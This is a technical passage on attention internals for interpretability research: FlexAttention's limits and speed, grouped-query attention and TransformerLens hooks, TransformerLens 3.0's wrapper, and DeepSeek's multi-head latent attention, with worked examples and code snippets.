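The function receives one score at a time and runs before softmax, so it can't express an edit that depends on the rest of the row, such as keeping only the five largest weights. It also can't average the patterns of two heads. *Flashlight* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives differential attention as an example of a design that doesn't fit FlexAttention's template. Differential attention runs attention twice and subtracts part of the second output from the first.

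Some edits that seem impossible have a simple workaround. For example, a researcher can get the same output as setting a key's weight to 0 after softmax, without rescaling the others, by blocking the key before softmax and multiplying the head output by the other keys' original share of the weight. Blocking key 3 before softmax gives a head output of 12.69, and multiplying this by the other keys' share, 0.335, gives 4.25, the output with key 3's weight set to 0 after softmax.

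Pasting in a pattern from another run is harder, because FlexAttention doesn't accept a ready-made pattern. But the pattern depends only on the queries, keys and mask, so a researcher can give the kernel the head's queries and keys from the other run and the values from the current one. The kernel then applies the other run's pattern to the current values without storing the pattern. This works with any fused kernel if the two texts have the same length and the head doesn't share its keys with other heads.

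Some patterns, such as a head's average pattern over many texts, don't come from a single set of queries and keys. In principle, the function could still produce them by ignoring the score and returning the logarithm of a stored weight, since softmax would turn the logarithms back into the same weights. One head's pattern for 4,096 tokens takes a manageable 32 MiB in a 16-bit format. But the kernel would have to read the stored table, and it isn't clear how well FlexAttention supports this. Seeger and colleagues say that its masks can't use a three-dimensional array as input. Colfax Research shows a similar function for the CuTe version of FlashAttention that looks up a number in such an array by text, head and distance between tokens. A sensible first test is to check that pasting a head's own pattern back in leaves its output unchanged.

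### How fast FlexAttention is

You et al. compared FlexAttention with FlashInfer and their own compiler, Flashlight, on H100 and A100 GPUs, using 16 heads of dimension 64 and texts of 512 to 16,000 tokens. FlashInfer was faster than FlexAttention in almost every case. The exception was ALiBi, which lowers each score in proportion to the distance between the tokens. For ALiBi, compiling the change into the kernel worked better than FlashInfer's approach. For attention variants that only change scores, Flashlight was up to 1.48 times as fast as FlexAttention, partly because FlexAttention's kernel always contains instructions for handling masks.

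Masks can save time because FlexAttention skips tiles that the mask blocks completely. But it first has to identify those tiles, and You et al. found this slow enough to outweigh the gain unless the user saves the result and reuses it. For a study that blocks many different pairs, it makes sense to build one causal mask for all heads and put each edit in the score function, because a separate mask for each edit would repeat the slow step.

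These tests used PyTorch 2.5.0, and Volodichev et al. used version 2.11, so current figures may differ. You et al. also timed ordinary PyTorch attention compiled with `torch.compile`, which splits the work over several kernels and stores the scores in between. It was almost always slower than FlexAttention, except for some masked variants on texts of about 1,000 tokens or fewer, where FlexAttention spent too much time preparing its mask. When they ran modified versions of Llama-3.2-1B on a series of recorded chat requests, the ordinary code ran out of memory, while FlexAttention completed the test.

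## TransformerLens and grouped-query attention: heads that share keys and values

A researcher can patch another run's attention pattern into a head under a fused kernel by supplying that run's queries and keys, but only if the head has its own keys. Most current open-weight models instead use grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Switching to slower, unfused code doesn't provide separate keys and values for each head, because the model never computes them.

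TransformerLens is a Python interpretability library that Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom published in 2022. Because attention heads share keys under grouped-query attention, its developers had to decide what a hook on a single head's key should return. Their original design offers two options. Version 3.0, from April 2026, works differently, and some older analysis code gives different results with it.

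### Why models share keys and values

During decoding, the model reads the keys and values of all earlier tokens from the KV cache each time it generates a token. Multi-query attention, an earlier design, reduced the amount of data read by having all the query heads in a layer share one key head and one value head. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp et al., 2023) proposed a compromise that divides the query heads into groups, each with one key head and one value head. Using a single group gives multi-query attention, and using one group per query head gives ordinary multi-head attention.

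Qwen3-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads in each of its 36 layers, so each key-value head serves four query heads. Counting from 0, query head $h$ uses key-value head $g$:

$$s_{ij}^{h} = \frac{q_i^{h} \cdot k_j^{g}}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad z_i^{h} = \sum_j p_{ij}^{h}\, v_j^{g}, \qquad g = \lfloor h/4 \rfloor$$

With 128 numbers per head at 2 bytes each, the cache takes 144 KiB per token, compared with 576 KiB if every query head had its own keys and values. For a text of 32,768 tokens, that is 4.5 GiB instead of 18 GiB. For each new token, an H100 takes about 1.4 milliseconds to read the smaller cache or 5.8 to read the larger one, plus about 5 milliseconds to read the model's weights.

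Ainslie and colleagues tested how sharing keys and values affects quality by converting T5 XXL, a Google model. They averaged the key and value matrices within each group of heads, then trained the model for a further 5% of its original training steps.

| Version of T5 XXL | Time per sample | Average score on seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 1.51 s | 47.2 |
| GQA with 8 groups | 0.28 s | 47.1 |
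| Multi-query | 0.24 s | 46.6 |

GQA was nearly as fast as multi-query attention and lost almost no quality. Ainslie and colleagues didn't compare the converted models with ones trained from scratch.

### What each head still has to itself

Qwen3-8B still has 32 attention patterns and 32 head outputs per layer, because each head has its own queries and its own block of the output projection.

| Quantity | Number per layer | Query heads affected by changing one |
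|---|---|---|
| Query | 32 | 1 |
| Key | 8 | 4 |
| Value | 8 | 4 |
| Attention pattern | 32 | 1 |
| Head output | 32 | 1 |

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information* (2026) points out that under grouped-query attention (GQA), zeroing one head's output still removes only that head's term from the layer's output. Crosbie and Shutova removed single heads, and blocked the induction pattern in them, in Llama-3-8B, which also uses GQA. Direct logit attribution also works as before.

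According to *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), GQA greatly simplifies the analysis of image-reading models such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in which 28 query heads share only 4 sets of keys and values.

### Eight keys or thirty-two in the hook

In TransformerLens's original design, the library's own code computes 8 keys and 8 values per token for a model like Qwen3-8B. TransformerLens's *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* (2026) shows this code. The hooks `hook_k` and `hook_v` run right after this step, so by default the user gets 8 heads from each. Just before calculating the scores, the code repeats each key four times in a row to match the 32 queries. It repeats the values the same way before calculating the head outputs.

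A user who forgets about the grouping can easily edit the wrong head:

```python
def zero_key(k, hook):
    k[:, :, 7, :] = 0
    return k
```

This line zeroes key head 7, which serves query heads 28 to 31, although it looks like an edit to query head 7. Query head 7 uses key head 1. The same line with index 20 would raise an error because there are only 8 key heads, but indices 0 to 7 run without one.

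The order of the copies also matters when writing the repetition by hand. The correct order is 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on, which `repeat_interleave` produces in PyTorch. Repeating the whole list instead, as 0, 1, 2 … 7, 0, 1, 2 …, gives tensors of the right shape but pairs only query heads 0, 10, 21 and 31 with the correct keys, so a test on head 0 alone would miss the error.

The second option is the `ungroup_grouped_query_attention` setting, added in version 2.6.0 according to TransformerLens' *Releases*. With this on, the library computes 32 keys and 32 values before the hooks run. The four copies in a group are identical until the user changes one.

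Ungrouping doesn't take much memory. At 4,096 tokens in a 16-bit format, a layer's keys grow from 8.4 MB to 33.6 MB, and its values grow by the same amount. By comparison, the layer's attention pattern takes about 1,070 MB. Peak memory use hardly changes, because the default code makes the same copies a moment later. However, the library computes every copy from scratch, which adds roughly 10% to the arithmetic in the forward pass.

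Memory use rises when a researcher changes what a single head's key is computed from, as in tracing paths between heads, because TransformerLens then stores a separate copy of the residual stream for each key head. In Qwen3-8B, these copies take 256 MiB per layer for 8 key heads and 1 GiB for 32, and the copies for the values take the same amount again.

Like Gemma 4, Qwen3 rescales its queries and keys. `hook_k` runs before this step, so doubling a key there has almost no effect on the scores. The tests measured in the coverage report of 30 April 2026 never ran this component's rescaling code, so comparing the scores with those from Hugging Face's version of the model is worthwhile.

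### Changing a key that four heads share

Suppose heads A and B belong to the same group, so they share the values 10, 20 and 30. For the current query, head A has the scores from the running example (1, 0 and 2), and head B has scores of 1, 0 and −1. A researcher sets the shared key 3 to zero, which makes its score 0 in every head in the group.

| | Score of key 3 | Weight on key 3 | Head output |
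|---|---|---|---|
| Head A before | 2 | 0.665 | 24.21 |
| Head A after | 0 | 0.212 | 16.36 |
| Head B before | −1 | 0.090 | 14.25 |
| Head B after | 0 | 0.212 | 16.36 |

The edit lowers head A's attention to the third token and raises head B's. If the model's prediction then changes, the researcher can't tell which head was responsible, and if it doesn't change, the two effects may have cancelled. (Head B also shows that zeroing a key doesn't block it.)

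With ungrouped keys, the researcher can zero head A's copy alone, and head B's output stays at 14.25. But the model's own cache can't store this edit. As *PeekKV* (2026) explains, the cache holds one key and one value per group for each token, so no input could give heads A and B different keys for the same token. To make the edit last while the model writes an answer, the researcher needs either a larger cache or code that repeats the edit for each new token.

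The right edit depends on the question. To find out what happens when a serving system deletes or compresses part of its cache, a researcher should change the shared key and value, because that is what the system would do. *PeekKV* selects which cache entries to delete for each group as a whole, because the system can free an entry's memory only when no head in the group needs it. *Periodic Weak Spots* (2026), which studies cache compression, also intervenes on whole groups. In a model with 16 query heads and 4 key-value heads, each intervention replaces the outputs of four heads together.

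A researcher who wants to know whether head A relies on an earlier head through head A's keys needs the ungrouped copy of the keys. Editing that copy for head A alone produces keys that the model's shared cache could not hold, but this seems a weak objection to the experiment. Changing head A's key for one token affects the model only by changing head A's scores for that token, and researchers already edit scores directly. The resulting row of weights still comes from softmax and sums to 1. However, the experiment can't show how the model would respond to a change in its real cache.

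Many studies can avoid the choice by editing a head's query, scores or output, which belong to that head alone. For example, Wang and colleagues' query edits work the same way under GQA.

Changing a value for one head doesn't require ungrouping either. If $v'_j$ is the new value, the head output becomes:

$$z'_i = z_i + p_{ij}\,(v'_j - v_j)$$

In the example, replacing value 3 with 0 for head A alone gives 24.21 + 0.665 × (0 − 30) = 4.25. The researcher needs only the weights on that token, which they can recompute from the LSE after a fused pass.

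Repeating the keys also makes pattern pasting possible again. The researcher gives the fused kernel 32 keys per token, with the other run's keys in one head's slot, and the kernel computes ordinary multi-head attention. Repeating the values likewise lets unmodified FlashAttention return column sums for each head.

### Reading the weights of heads in a group

Researchers also study heads without running the model, by multiplying their weight matrices together. Elhage and colleagues describe each head with two products. $W_Q^h (W_K^g)^\top$ determines which tokens attend to which, and $W_V^g W_O^h$ determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. (Here each token's vector is a row that the matrices multiply from the right.)

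Under GQA, the four heads in a group share $W_K$ and $W_V$ but have different $W_Q$ and $W_O$. Their queries can therefore match different features of the same 128-dimensional key, and they may write the same 128-dimensional value in different directions. For example, one head might use the information to raise a word's probability while another uses it to lower that probability.

The same asymmetry appears in pruning, which deletes weights to make a model smaller. *QK-Wanda* (2026) notes that deleting a query weight changes one head, while deleting a key weight changes the scores of every head in the group. It therefore rates each key weight using the queries of all the heads that share it.

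Sharing also makes some statistics misleading. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) used TransformerLens to measure, from the weights, how strongly the output of each head in Llama-3.1-8B could feed into each later head. Heads in the same group had almost identical connection profiles, with a cosine similarity of 0.997 for connections through keys and 0.995 for those through values. As Li and colleagues say, this follows from the design, because heads in a group use the same key and value matrices. Clustering heads by their weights is therefore likely to recover the groups, and the 32 heads in a layer don't count as 32 independent observations.

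In Qwen3-8B, the product of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ also leaves out the rescaling and position encoding applied between the two matrices, so it only approximates how the head computes its scores.

### Whether heads in a group behave alike

Li and colleagues also measured the size of each head's contribution to the residual stream at every token in about 49,000 tokens of text. They removed the part predictable from the size of the stream itself, then correlated the results between heads in the same layer. The correlations had an average strength of 0.360 between heads in the same group and 0.176 between heads in different groups.

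So heads in a group behave more alike, but a correlation of 0.36 corresponds to only about 13% shared variance. Some of that correlation may also come from the size of the shared value vectors. If a token's value vector is large, every head in the group that attends to it will tend to produce a large output, even if the heads write in unrelated directions. The measure doesn't include which tokens the heads attend to.

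Other evidence concerns whole layers. *HydraHead* (2026) compared head outputs in Qwen3-1.7B and found that most layers contained at least one pair pointing in nearly unrelated directions, but it didn't separate pairs by group. *ProxyAttn* (2025) speeds up the processing of long texts by using a few heads to select the parts that the others attend to. One such head was enough to represent all 32 in a Llama model, while a Qwen model with seven query heads per key head needed about four. The paper suggests that the Qwen model's larger groups may be the reason, but this is a guess, since the two models differ in many other ways. Also, heads that attend to the same parts of a long text can still use them differently.

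Researchers should measure each head separately. Attention patterns and outputs are available for each head, so treating one head as representative of its group saves little.

### When one ablation removes seven heads

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that GQA makes models easier to interpret because it concentrates a task in very few heads. Venkatesh compared Pythia models, which use ordinary multi-head attention, with Qwen2.5 models, which use GQA. On the task with Mary and John, he counted how many heads had to be ablated (removed) to destroy 80% of the model's preference for the right name. It took two to five heads in Pythia models and one in every Qwen2.5 model.

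However, the two counts use different units. Venkatesh explains that ablating one key-value head in Qwen2.5 disables all the query heads that use it. Each key-value head serves seven query heads in the 0.5B and 7B models and six in the 1.5B model. In the two smaller models, that is half of the layer's query heads. Pythia's circuit for this task may be the smaller one if both are counted in query heads.

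His list of the most important heads suggests the same problem. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top five are heads 6 to 10 of the first layer, and query heads 6 to 11 share a key-value head. The top five in each of the other two models also belong to a single group. The most likely explanation is that he ran the same ablation several times under different head numbers, although the heads could instead have similar effects.

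The results for factual recall are harder to explain this way. When Venkatesh tested each model family on a shared set of facts, the Pythia models needed 50 to 135 ablations and the Qwen2.5 models again needed one, a large gap even if that one ablation counts as seven. But the paper also gives a figure of eight for the smallest Qwen2.5 model. For the larger two, it attributes an accuracy drop of over 90% to a single key-value head in one place and to all the first layer's heads in another. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families differ in training data and tokenizer as well as attention, so a proper test would need matched models.

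Zeroing individual head outputs would have made the counts comparable, and TransformerLens allows this under GQA.

### TransformerLens 3.0 wraps the original model

Until 2026, TransformerLens's developers rewrote each supported model in the library's own code. Larson (2026) writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that each new architecture took a lot of work and that any difference from the Hugging Face version could cause bugs. In version 3.0, a class called `TransformerBridge` loads the Hugging Face model and attaches hooks to it, using a small adapter for each architecture. It launched with support for 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. The older class, `HookedTransformer`, still works, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version.

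This makes it more likely, but doesn't guarantee, that the instrumented model behaves like the one in use. The wrapper always loads models with eager attention, even if the user doesn't ask for patterns, so that hooks can capture the attention scores and weights. According to comments in TransformerLens's source code, eager attention's results differ from SDPA's by about 0.001 in a 32-bit format. The wrapper also loads models in 32 bits by default. For Qwen3-8B, the weights then take up about 33 GB instead of 16, and rounding differs from the 16-bit model most people run. Passing `dtype=torch.bfloat16` loads the model in 16 bits instead.

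Editing the attention pattern may not change the model's output, so it needs a test first. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.attention module* describes a basic attention component that hands the whole attention step to Hugging Face's code and applies hooks only before and after it. If a model's pattern hook receives a copy after that step has finished, changing the copy won't affect the output. Setting one head's pattern to 0 and checking whether that head's output also becomes 0 would show whether edits take effect in a given model.

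### Grouped heads in the new version

In the wrapper, `hook_k` is another name for the output of the model's key projection, which for Qwen3-8B contains 8 heads. Editing one of them affects the four query heads that share it, as in the old default. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* lists no equivalent of the ungrouping setting. To isolate one query head, a researcher has to edit its scores or output, or stay with `HookedTransformer`.

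The weight matrices have changed too. The old `W_K` returned 32 matrices per layer, with each shared one repeated four times. The new attention component returns 8, although TransformerLens's migration guide lists `W_K` among the features that need no changes. Code that loops over 32 heads will fail at the ninth, and before that it will pair most queries with the wrong keys. The remedy for one layer is:

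```python
W_K = bridge.blocks[5].attn.W_K.repeat_interleave(4, dim=0)
```

The wrapper's own code contains similar assumptions. Its `QK` shortcut multiplies the query matrices by the key matrices without repeating the key matrices first. On Qwen3-8B this should raise an error rather than return a wrong result, because PyTorch can't match 32 query heads with 8 key heads. Another function reshapes the key matrix as if it had as many heads as the queries, and ignores any error that results. Other parts of the library use the right number, so it isn't clear whether this mistake ever affects users.

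People who add new models can make the same mistake. If an adapter doesn't specify the number of key-value heads, the standard conversion uses the number of query heads, according to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py*. For Qwen3-8B, this would divide the 1,024 key dimensions into 32 heads of 32 dimensions instead of 8 heads of 128. Printing the shape of `W_K` is a quick way to catch the mistake.

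### Weight processing is now optional

`HookedTransformer` also changed a model's weights when it loaded them. The changes leave the predictions the same, apart from rounding, but make the internal values easier to interpret. `TransformerBridge` keeps the original weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which applies four changes:

- It multiplies each normalisation step's learned scaling into the matrices that follow.
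- It subtracts the mean from the matrices that write to the residual stream. This is harmless only if the model's normalisation subtracts the mean as well, which Qwen3's doesn't, so the step has to be skipped there.

- It centres the matrix that produces the logits, since adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. For models that cap their logits, the library turns this step off, because there it would change the predictions.
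- It moves the constant part of the values, the value bias, into the layer's output bias.

A script that used the old defaults can therefore give different results in version 3.0 without raising an error. For example, direct logit attribution projects onto the output vectors, which is misleading, according to TransformerLens's code comments, if the user hasn't folded in the normalisation weights.

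Zeroing a head can also give a different result after processing. Suppose the values of 10, 20 and 30 in the running example include a bias of 5. With the original weights, the head output is 24.21, and zeroing the head removes all of it. After processing, the values are 5, 15 and 25, and the head output is 19.21. The remaining 5 is in the layer's output bias, which zeroing the head doesn't change. The model's predictions are therefore the same in both cases until the head is zeroed. This affects GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, which have value biases, but not Qwen3, which has none. Replacing the head output with its average avoids the problem, because the average includes the bias whenever the head output does.

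## DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention: one compressed vector for all heads

In multi-head latent attention (MLA), every head in a layer gets its keys and values from one compressed vector per token. Changing that vector can therefore affect every head in the layer, whereas changing a key in grouped-query attention affects only the few heads that share it. DeepSeek introduced MLA in 2024 with DeepSeek-V2 and kept it in V3. Each head still has its own keys and values in the model's equations, but the code that runs the model may never calculate them.

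### What the model stores for each token

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the equations. Let $x_j$ be the vector that enters the attention layer for token $j$, which has 7,168 numbers in V3. The layer compresses it to a vector $c_j$ of 512 numbers, and each head $h$ multiplies $c_j$ by its own matrices to get a key and a value of 128 numbers each:

$$c_j = W_{DKV}\,x_j, \qquad k_j^h = W_{UK}^h\,c_j, \qquad v_j^h = W_{UV}^h\,c_j$$

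None of these vectors has a position encoding. The layer makes a separate position key of 64 numbers, which all heads share, by applying the usual rotation (RoPE) to another projection of $x_j$:

$$r_j = \text{RoPE}(W_{KR}\,x_j)$$

The layer also compresses queries, to 1,536 numbers. From these, each head gets a content query $q_i^h$ of 128 numbers and a position query $u_i^h$ of 64. The score is the sum of a content part and a position part:

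$$s_{ij}^h = \frac{q_i^h \cdot k_j^h + u_i^h \cdot r_j}{\sqrt{128 + 64}}$$

V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads each. It normalises both compressed vectors with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned number. These equations leave out that step, so from here on $c$ means the normalised vector.

While generating text, the model has to keep only $c_j$ and $r_j$, or 576 numbers per token in each layer. Ordinary attention with 128 heads of 128 numbers would keep 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768, which is 57 times as many. A tutorial by McCormick (2025) gives a ratio of 28.44 because it counts only the keys or only the values, which is 16,384 numbers. In a 16-bit format, V3's cache takes 69 KiB per token over all its layers, less than half of what the far smaller Qwen3-8B needs with grouped-query attention. A text of 32,768 tokens takes 2.1 GiB, compared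 with 122 GiB for ordinary attention.

DeepSeek reported that MLA also performed better than ordinary attention. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) calls this surprising, since compression can only remove information. It suggests that the separate position key may be responsible, but it found no published experiment that tested this.

### Calculating scores without building keys

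The small cache would be of little use if the model had to rebuild 128 keys for every earlier token each time it generated a new one. It can avoid this because

$$q \cdot (W c) = (W^\top q) \cdot c$$

Take $q = (1, 0)$, $c = (1, 2)$ and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key is $Wc = (3, 2)$, and its dot product with $q$ is 3. Transforming the query instead gives $W^\top q = (1, 1)$, and its dot product with $c$ is also 3. The second method transforms each query once and compares it directly with the stored vector of every earlier token, so it never computes the keys.

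Values work the same way, because a weighted sum of projected vectors equals the projection of their weighted sum:

$$z_i = \sum_j p_{ij}\,(W_{UV}\,c_j) = W_{UV} \sum_j p_{ij}\,c_j$$

Suppose a later token has $c = (2, 1)$. Its score is also 3, so if these are the only two tokens and the position part is equal for both, each gets a weight of 0.5. Let the value matrix be

$$W_{UV} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

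The two values are (1, 3) and (2, 3), and their average is (1.5, 3). Averaging the compressed vectors first gives (1.5, 1.5), and multiplying that by $W_{UV}$ gives (1.5, 3) again.

The expanded form, which *TyphoonMLA* (2025) calls naive, builds the keys and values. The absorbed form moves the matrices to the other side. *TransMLA* (2025) points out that the absorbed form amounts to multi-query attention with very wide heads, because every head compares its query with the same stored vector.

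Absorption is also why DeepSeek uses a separate position key. Applying RoPE to a content key would put a rotation $R$ between the query and $W$. The transformed query would then be $W^\top R^\top q$. Because $R$ changes with the distance between the two tokens, the model would need a different transformed query for every distance. DeepSeek avoided this by leaving the 128 content numbers unrotated.

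The absorbed form needs more arithmetic per pair of tokens. Each head in V3 does 576 multiplications for a score and 512 for the value, compared with 192 and 128 in the expanded form. That is 3.4 times as many as the expanded form and about 4 times as many as ordinary attention with 128-number heads, which agrees with McCormick's estimate. But the absorbed form avoids expanding the stored tokens, which would take about 17 million multiplications per token in each layer. On these figures, it needs less arithmetic overall when fewer than about 170 new tokens attend to a long stored text. It therefore suits decode, where the model usually processes one new token at a time, while the expanded form suits prefill.

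### Which tensors a hook can reach

Hugging Face's Transformers builds every head's keys and values before the attention step, in both prefill and decode. If the code also caches them in that form, each token takes 40,960 numbers per layer, 71 times as many as the compressed cache. vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, uses the expanded form for prefill and the absorbed form for decode. The choice determines which tensors exist while the model runs. For DeepSeek-V3 they have these sizes:

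| Tensor | Expanded form | Absorbed form |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 192 numbers per head | 576 per head |
| Key | 192 per head | 576, the same for all heads |
| Value | 128 per head | 512, the same for all heads |
| Output of the attention kernel | 128 per head | 512 per head |
| Input to the output projection | 128 per head | 128 per head |

In the absorbed form, the kernel returns a weighted mixture of compressed vectors for each head. The code multiplies this mixture by the head's value matrix to get the head output $z$, then applies the output projection. Engineers could merge the two matrices in advance and skip $z$, but *TPLA* (2025) notes that they usually don't, because the merged matrix would be impractically large. In V3 it would have 470 million numbers per layer, compared with 126 million for the two separate matrices. So a researcher can still remove a head by zeroing the 128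 numbers in its $z$ before the output projection, and direct logit attribution works, whichever form the model runs in.

Hooks on keys and values are less dependable. In vLLM, the `kv_b_proj` module holds the matrices that expand $c$. vLLM runs this module during prefill, but reads its weights directly for the absorbed form. A hook on the module would therefore collect keys and values for the prompt but not for the answer, without raising an error. On long prompts, vLLM also expands the stored vectors in chunks to save memory, so all the keys may never exist at once.

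A researcher can calculate the missing keys from the cache, since $k = Wc$. The model didn't use these keys, but they give the same scores apart from rounding. It's simpler to recover a head's attention weights in the absorbed form, from the transformed query, the stored vectors and the kernel's LSE. All 128 heads share the stored vectors, which take 36 MiB per layer for a text of 32,768 tokens.

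This calculation requires the right logarithm base and the right scale. Some MLA kernels return the LSE as a base-2 logarithm, and vLLM's code records which base each kernel uses. In the three-key example, the LSE of 2.408 would come back as 3.474, and the usual formula would then give key 3 a weight of 0.229 instead of 0.665. DeepSeek also introduced another scaling factor when it extended V3 to long texts, so taking the scale from the loaded model's code is safer than assuming $\sqrt{192}$.

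### The MLA component in TransformerLens

TransformerLens 3.0 normally keeps as much of Hugging Face's code as it can, but it reimplements the attention step for MLA. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.mla_attention module*, this version goes through the same stages as Hugging Face's DeepSeek-V3 code and puts a hook at each one. It uses the expanded form, so each head has its own keys and values that users can read or edit.

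| Hook | What it holds | Heads affected by editing one vector |
|---|---|---|
| `hook_kv_latent` | Compressed vector for keys and values | All |
| `hook_q_latent` | Compressed vector for queries | All |
| `hook_rot_k` | Position key after rotation | All |
| `hook_rot_q` | Position queries after rotation | One |
| `hook_q`, `hook_k`, `hook_v` | Finished queries, keys and values | One |
| `hook_attn_scores`, `hook_pattern` | Scores and attention weights | One |
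| `hook_z` | Head outputs | One |

Code written for other models may need changes. In the library's standard attention component, `hook_k` gives the key before rotation, but for latent attention it gives the complete key, including the rotated position part. `hook_z` is another name for the input to the output projection, so in V3 it should be a single vector of 16,384 numbers, with head 7 in entries 896 to 1,023.

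Because the component calculates the pattern itself, edits to the pattern should affect the model's output. Storing patterns takes memory, as it does with any method, and having 128 heads increases the amount. At 4,096 tokens, the patterns take 4 GiB per layer in a 16-bit format, or 244 GiB for all 61 layers.

The model's size is a bigger obstacle. TransformerLens supports DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 through its *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.deepseek_v3 module*. V3 has 671 billion parameters, so its weights take 1.3 TB in 16 bits and twice that in the 32-bit format that TransformerLens uses by default. GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also uses MLA and is a more practical choice. NVIDIA's *GLM-4.7 and GLM-4.7-Flash* lists its size as about 30 billion parameters, or roughly 60 GB in 16 bits.

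### A rotation setting that the code read but never applied

Rewriting the attention step gives researchers more hooks, but the new code can differ from the original. TransformerLens's developers found such a difference in 2026 when they added support for GLM-4.7-Flash, and recorded the fix in the project's repository.

RoPE rotates numbers in pairs, and each model pairs them in one of two ways. In the interleaved layout, the first of the position key's 64 numbers pairs with the second, and the third with the fourth. In the non-interleaved layout, the first pairs with the 33rd, the second with the 34th, and so on. A model's `rope_interleave` setting specifies the layout. The MLA component read this setting but didn't apply it, so it always used the non-interleaved layout.

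For example, suppose a position query is (1, 0, 0, 0) and a position key is (0, 1, 0, 0). The model rotates the first pair by 90 degrees for each token of distance and leaves the second pair alone. If the key belongs to the previous token, the interleaved layout turns it into (1, 0, 0, 0) relative to the query, and the position part of the score is 1. In the other layout, the key's 1 is in the pair that doesn't rotate, so the position part is 0. When a token attends to itself, the distance is 0 and both layouts give the same answer.

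The developers measured a maximum difference of about 0.005 between the component and the original code. After the repair, a tiny test version of GLM-4.7-Flash matched Hugging Face's model exactly. DeepSeek-V3 also uses the interleaved layout by default, so the repair also corrected the path that tests its attention component. The existing tests for DeepSeek models passed unchanged after the repair, so they had presumably not detected the error.

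The developers were testing in 32 bits, but in BF16 an error of 0.005 would be easy to dismiss as rounding. The error might also be larger in a trained model, whose attention probably depends much more on position than that of their test model, which had random weights. When the same developers added ERNIE 4.5, a trained model from Baidu, they found that using the wrong layout in another attention component changed the logits by up to 13.6.

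The layout can vary within one model. According to code comments in MaxText, Google's library for training language models, MLA uses the interleaved layout, while the small network that selects tokens in some newer MLA models uses the non-interleaved one. The best way to catch a layout error is to compare the instrumented model's predictions with the original's in 32-bit precision, using trained weights and a text long enough for the distance between tokens to affect the predictions.

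### Building weight matrices for one head

TransformerLens doesn't provide the usual `W_Q`, `W_K` and `W_V` for MLA models, because each of these is now a product of two matrices with a normalisation step between them. Its documentation directs users to the weights of the separate modules. For head 7 of DeepSeek-V3, with `attn` as Hugging Face's attention module, the calculation is:

```python
kv = attn.kv_b_proj.weight.view(128, 256, 512)
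W_UK, W_UV = kv[:, :128], kv[:, 128:]
W_UQ = attn.q_b_proj.weight.view(128, 192, 1536)[:, :128]
W_O = attn.o_proj.weight.view(7168, 128, 128)

QK = W_UQ[7].T @ W_UK[7]    # 1536 x 512
OV = W_O[:, 7] @ W_UV[7]    # 7168 x 512
```

`QK` is the merged query-key matrix that *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) derives. It gives the content part of a score, before scaling, directly from the two compressed vectors. `OV` maps a token's $c$ to what the head writes to the residual stream when it attends to that token.

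The rows of `kv_b_proj` alternate between key and value matrices, starting with head 0's key matrix, then head 0's value matrix, then head 1's key matrix and so on. Papers such as *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) instead treat the key and value matrices as separate and give each head one slice of each. Someone who assumed that the first half of the rows held all the keys would get matrices of the right shape, but the "key matrix" for head 7 would be the value matrix of head 3.

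To express either matrix in terms of the residual stream, a researcher also multiplies by the compression matrices and RMSNorm's learned weights. This omits only the normalisation's division by one positive number per token.

No single matrix can describe the whole score, because the position part contains a rotation that depends on distance:

$$u_i \cdot r_j = (W_{QR}\,c_i^Q)^\top R_{j-i}\,(W_{KR}\,x_j)$$

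Here $c_i^Q$ is the compressed query and $W_{QR}$ is the head's matrix for position queries. Each head therefore has one fixed content matrix and a different position matrix for every distance. A head that always attends to the previous token might do so almost entirely through the position part, and a researcher would then learn very little from its content matrix.

Still, MLA is easier to analyse in this respect than most models with RoPE, where the rotation affects the whole key and even the content matrix is only an approximation. In MLA, the first 128 numbers of a head's query and key give the content part of a score and the last 64 give the position part. A researcher can therefore calculate how much each part contributes to a given attention weight, which those other models don't allow.

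### What an edit changes

Changing $c$ for one token changes that token's keys and values in all 128 heads. As with editing a shared key under grouped-query attention, this matches what a damaged or compressed cache would do, but it can't show which head was responsible for the effect or whether that head used the key or the value.

Replacing everything the model stores for a token means replacing both the compressed vector $c$ and the position key $r$. Replacing only $c$ leaves the $r$ from the original text. The position key may also carry some content, because the layer calculates it from the full vector $x_j$ and nothing forces it to represent only position.

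Editing one head's expanded key changes only that head, but it may create a combination of keys that no compressed vector could produce. In the two-number example, head A has the key (3, 2). Suppose head B's key matrix leaves $c$ unchanged, so its key is (1, 2). A's key is (0, 0) only when $c$ is (0, 0), which makes B's key (0, 0) too. So no $c$ can set A's key to zero while B keeps its own. In V3, 512 numbers determine 32,768, so nearly every edit to a single head creates a combination that no $c$ could produce.

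This objection seems weak when the question is about one head, as it does under grouped-query attention. In V3, almost any 128-number content key for that head could probably have come from some 512-number $c$, although that $c$ would also have given the other heads different keys. The absorbed form has no expanded keys to edit, so during decode the researcher would have to change the head's scores instead.

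A good compromise is to take $c'$ from another text and give it to one head only. For head 7, the researcher calculates $W_{UK}^7 c'$ and $W_{UV}^7 c'$ and writes them into that head's slots in `hook_k` and `hook_v`. Head 7 then receives a content key and a value that come from the same vector, which a real text produced.

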